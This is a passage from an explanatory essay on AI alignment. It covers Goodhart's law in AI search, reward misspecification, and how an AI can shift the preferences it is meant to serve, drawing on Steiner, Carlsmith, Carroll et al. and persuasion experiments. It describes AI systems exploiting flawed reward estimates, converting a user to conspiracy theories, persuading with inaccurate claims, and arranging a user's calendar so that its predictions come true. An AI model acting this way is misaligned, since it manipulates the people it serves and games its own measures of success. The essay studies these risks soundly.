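An answer such as "70% likely" can hide the same difference. In one group of 100 men like Nadia's father, 70 might always accept a ventilator and 30 always refuse one. In another group of 100, each man might accept 70% of the time he was asked. If a doctor asks each man once, about 70 in each group will say yes, so predicting yes for everyone will be right about 70% of the time in both. If the doctor asks again, everyone in the first group will repeat his answer, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the second group will.

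An AI that learned more about the men in the first group could eventually be right about all of them. In the second group, it could do better than 70% only by learning about the occasion, such as how the doctor would word the question, because the men have no firmer wishes. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by asking healthy people more than once. Nadia's father is unconscious, so nobody can ask him, and he may only ever have leaned towards yes.

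## What happens when an AI acts on its model and changes what people want

A digital twin only has to answer questions, but an AI that acted for Nadia would also search through many options for the one its model of her rates highest. This search can go badly wrong even if the model predicts her well in ordinary cases. The problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, though its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. One requires only that the AI's estimates contain errors and that it picks the option with the highest estimate.

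### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose the AI is looking for a weekend trip that Nadia would enjoy. The true values of the trips follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI's estimate for each trip is its true value plus an error, and the errors follow the same bell curve. The table shows the average results when the AI picks the trip with the highest estimate.

| Trips compared | Estimate for the chosen trip | Its error | Its true value | Its true value if the AI badly misunderstands a few trips |
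|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

A trip usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the AI overrates it. True values and errors vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the winning estimate. As the search grows from ten trips to a million, the chosen trip's true value and the AI's error about it both triple. Nadia will enjoy the trip less than the AI expects, but the larger search is still worth making.

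In the last column, the AI also misunderstands 1 trip in 10,000 and overrates it by an extra amount between 0 and 1,000. A set of ten trips hardly ever includes a misunderstood one, but a million trips include about 100, and the AI nearly always picks the one it overrates most, by about 990. The size of the misunderstanding is unrelated to how good the trip is, so Nadia does little better than if the AI had picked at random. If the AI misunderstood only 1 trip in a billion, a million trips would include one about 0.1% of the time, and searching a million would again get Nadia a better trip than searching ten.

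El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved more general results of this kind. If errors follow a bell curve, the link between estimates and true values weakens among the top options, but only very slowly. If very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, choosing more selectively can make the result worse. As a rough guide to such cases, they calculate that when the correlation between estimates and true values is 0.9, choosing from fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that the outcome depends mainly on whether extremely good options or extremely large errors are more common.

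Most of these results assume that errors are unrelated to true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. Searching harder then drives the true value of the chosen option towards the lowest possible. Something similar could happen if the AI rated weekends by how cheerful Nadia would sound afterwards. It might greatly overrate a weekend on a drug that left her unable to tell how ill she was.

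The method of search matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for some rewards with frequent extreme values, picking the best of a fixed number of a language model's answers avoids the most severe form of the problem, but training the model to seek the same rewards does not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises an imperfect measure, unless people specify that measure in astronomical detail. An agent with limited abilities can use the same measure to improve on the present. Similarly, in the last column of the table, Nadia does best when the AI compares a thousand trips.

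A superintelligent AI might notice that no trip could be worth 990 to Nadia and discard the estimate, but to do this it must know roughly how its errors are distributed. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's highest scores go to the best options. The check requires outcomes that somebody has already judged, and there are none for the options least like anything Nadia has tried.

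### Mistaking a means for an end

An AI can also slightly misjudge why someone chooses a thing, and then exploit that error. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to Nadia. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day spent packing is worth −1, and a day with her old friends is worth 20. An invitation arrives after 100 ordinary days on average. She then packs for a day and visits for a day, so each round takes an average of 102 days and is worth 19, or about 0.19 a day.

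The AI sees that Nadia is happy to pack and gives packing a value of 1 instead of −1. Its figures for the other two kinds of day are right. By its figures, a round is worth 21, or about 0.21 a day, but a life of packing is worth 1 a day. It therefore keeps her packing forever, which is the worst life available to her.

Van Roy reports a case from the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained an AI on people's choices between short clips of play. The AI climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People had presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the AI had learned to value being close.

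### Steiner's two accounts of Goodhart's law

The table of trips has a column for Nadia's true values. In *Goodhart*, Steiner calls this way of thinking *Absolute Goodhart*. On this view, Nadia has true values, and the AI's estimate matches them closely in ordinary life. When the AI pursues the estimate hard, it brings about unusual situations in which the two differ. The estimate therefore has to be almost exactly right to avoid disaster.

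Steiner prefers an account he calls *Relative Goodhart*, which does not refer to true values. Several admissible readings of what Nadia wants agree in ordinary life, and the failure occurs when an AI pursues one of them into situations where they disagree. On easy problems, the two accounts give the same verdict. For example, if an AI kept Nadia packing forever, that would be a failure on every sensible reading of what she wants.

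The accounts give different advice about unfamiliar situations. Suppose an AI has ten possible readings of what Nadia wants and is comparing two plans for her. The first plan, a flat nearer the station, scores 7 on all ten readings. The second, life in a simulated city with copies of all her friends, scores 2 on nine readings and 1,000 on the tenth. If one of the readings is true and each is equally likely, the second plan's expected score is (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8, so the AI should prefer it. Someone who believes people have true values can still object that the 1,000 is probably an error and that the AI should gather more evidence before it acts. But on that account the second plan might be wonderful, and a good enough estimate would justify choosing it.

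Steiner thinks no reading of a person's preferences is the true one, and he does not expect to find a hidden paradise in the strange situations where the readings disagree. The notion of human preferences breaks down there, which he considers bad in itself. He advises an AI to be cautious about creating such situations and to interpret a person as she wants to be interpreted. Nadia might well want the AI to give most weight to the readings on which she dislikes a plan. More data about the world would not by itself justify relaxing this caution.

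A cautious method that suits both accounts is for the AI to pick at random from the trips with the top 1% of its million estimates, instead of picking the trip with the highest. It would have badly misunderstood only about 1% of these trips, so the average true value of its pick would be about 1.9 instead of 0.1. However, it would seldom find the best trip, and on a hard problem nearly all of the top 1% of plans might fail.

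A commenter on *Goodhart* objected that every option is sometimes unfamiliar, because the future is unlike the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. This is a serious problem for an AI that avoids everything new, but less so for one that avoids only situations where the readings disagree. Nadia's great-grandmother had never seen a washing machine, but on any sensible reading of her preferences, she would have wanted one. But an AI can only check the readings it has thought of, and they might agree because they share a mistake.

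### People with slightly different values

Yudkowsky argues that human value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worthless. If an AI had all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Carlsmith points out that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. People's values differ slightly too, and some of his friends would be content with a future Yudkowsky considers worthless.

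Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most ordinary choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

One reply is that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Another reply, which he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, is that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, an error that learning systems seldom make. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that generate faces almost never leave it out. This is a good reason to doubt that every small error is fatal, although these programs are not searching for the most extreme face they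 can find.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone, human or AI, with unlimited power to optimise the world. People with different values live together partly because none of them has such power. This is only moderately comforting, since powerful AI systems might upset the balance. He also thinks many people would do far better with such power than an AI that cared only about paperclips.

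A commenter on the essay argued that adding powerful agents with different values doesn't always make things worse for us. If it did, population growth would make things worse too, but few people would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each would have a larger share of the power. The commenter accepted that the comparison fails if the AI systems are warlike or band together against people.

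The argument also applies within a single life. Carlsmith notes that a person's values may shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love. If small differences in values are always disastrous, then Nadia at 30 should not trust Nadia at 50 with much power, or let an AI serve what she wants at 50. Most of us are not that suspicious of our later selves, though we might be if we knew that someone had deliberately influenced what they want.

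### Which self an AI should serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI's actions can change the wants it is supposed to satisfy. In a standard model of decision-making, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>. The designer then has to decide which θ's reward function should score each action.

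In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but he would score it at 100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI can show him the theories once a day for ten days, and that doing nothing for all ten days scores 0.

| Who judges the ten days | Score for showing Bob conspiracy theories every day |
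|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

Bob at first wants the AI to leave him alone, but later he is glad that it didn't. An AI that tries to please Bob from day to day will convert him, because one bad day will be followed by nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this kind of goal. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the bottom row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

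Always letting the earlier self decide can go wrong. If Bob already believed the conspiracy theories when the AI arrived, this rule would require the AI to keep him believing them, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served the earlier Derek would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

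We cannot determine from the scores alone which self is right. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose Bob hates the exercises his physiotherapist prescribes but comes to value them after a day. Most of us would side with the later Bob, even though the scores would be the same.

They compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts and find flaws in all of them. Some rules use the *natural evolution* of a person's wants, meaning how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing. This defines influence, but what would have happened anyway is not always better, since Bob's cousin might have converted him without the AI.

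The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as the result of the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule permits no action. For Nadia, it would let an AI protect her savings, which all her possible selves would appreciate, but it would probably keep the AI out of her decision about moving. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of the best action will work when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a definition.

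*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats preferences as something people build through interaction, including interaction with AI. It distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can change. For instance, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. Asking about a preference can also change it, much as Chater thought.

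Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how AI systems influence the way preferences develop, so that this influence is free of manipulation and fits what people endorse on reflection. This seems right about weak preferences, such as Nadia's about the move. But the earlier difficulties remain, because what she endorses on reflection may depend on what the AI has said to her.

### How far an AI can move people

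In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how much an AI can influence people when it is instructed to persuade them. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

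The AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

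The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. An ideal advisor would not endorse a want based on an inaccurate claim, but the person who has that want may not notice anything wrong.

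The influence also extended to donations. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. People may have fairly settled attitudes that they return to after being swayed, or they may have just forgotten the arguments.

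These were single conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers and little at stake. The results do not show that an AI could talk Nadia into leaving her friends, or what would happen if she talked to the same AI every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. An AI might also change what she wants without intending to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple system whose recommendations changed its user's preferences, and found that optimising its measure of success could become harmful. They point out that tests on a fixed set of data miss this effect. Most tests of digital twins use fixed data, since the person's answers are already recorded when the twin predicts them.

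### Knowing a want one helped to produce

Influence can make an AI look as though it knows people better than it does. Suppose Nadia is equally likely to move to another city or stay where she is, and the AI predicts that she will move. If it then spends a month sending her flat listings and appealing facts about the other city, it might raise the chance to 90%. Its prediction is now much more likely to be correct, though the AI has learned nothing about her.

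To test whether an AI makes its predictions come true by influencing people, researchers could have it record predictions about 1,000 people who face a similar decision, then let it talk to a random half of them. If it was right about 85% of the people it talked to and 55% of the others, its influence would account for the extra 30 percentage points. If it was right about 85% of both groups, it would have predicted the decisions without needing to affect them.

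But some people who influence a want know something about it beforehand. Suppose Nadia's sister is sure that Nadia would love swimming in the sea, and nags her until she tries it. Nadia loves it and now wants to go every week. She would not have this want without her sister, but her sister was right about how Nadia would feel in the water, and the nagging did not make that true. Suppose instead that her sister had got her to go by pretending that all her friends would be there, and Nadia had kept going only in the hope of seeing them. Her sister would then have created a want without knowing anything about whether Nadia would like the sea.

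So a predictor who helps to produce a want can still know that it suits the person, if something other than the influence makes this true. Nadia's enjoyment does this for the sea, but there may be nothing similar for the move. In the earlier example, Nadia moves if she talks to her aunt before her old friend, and stays if she talks to him first. If an AI knows this and manages her calendar, it can book lunch with the aunt for Tuesday and the friend for Thursday, and correctly predict that she will want to move by the weekend. If it had swapped the lunches, it could have predicted just as correctly that she would want to stay.
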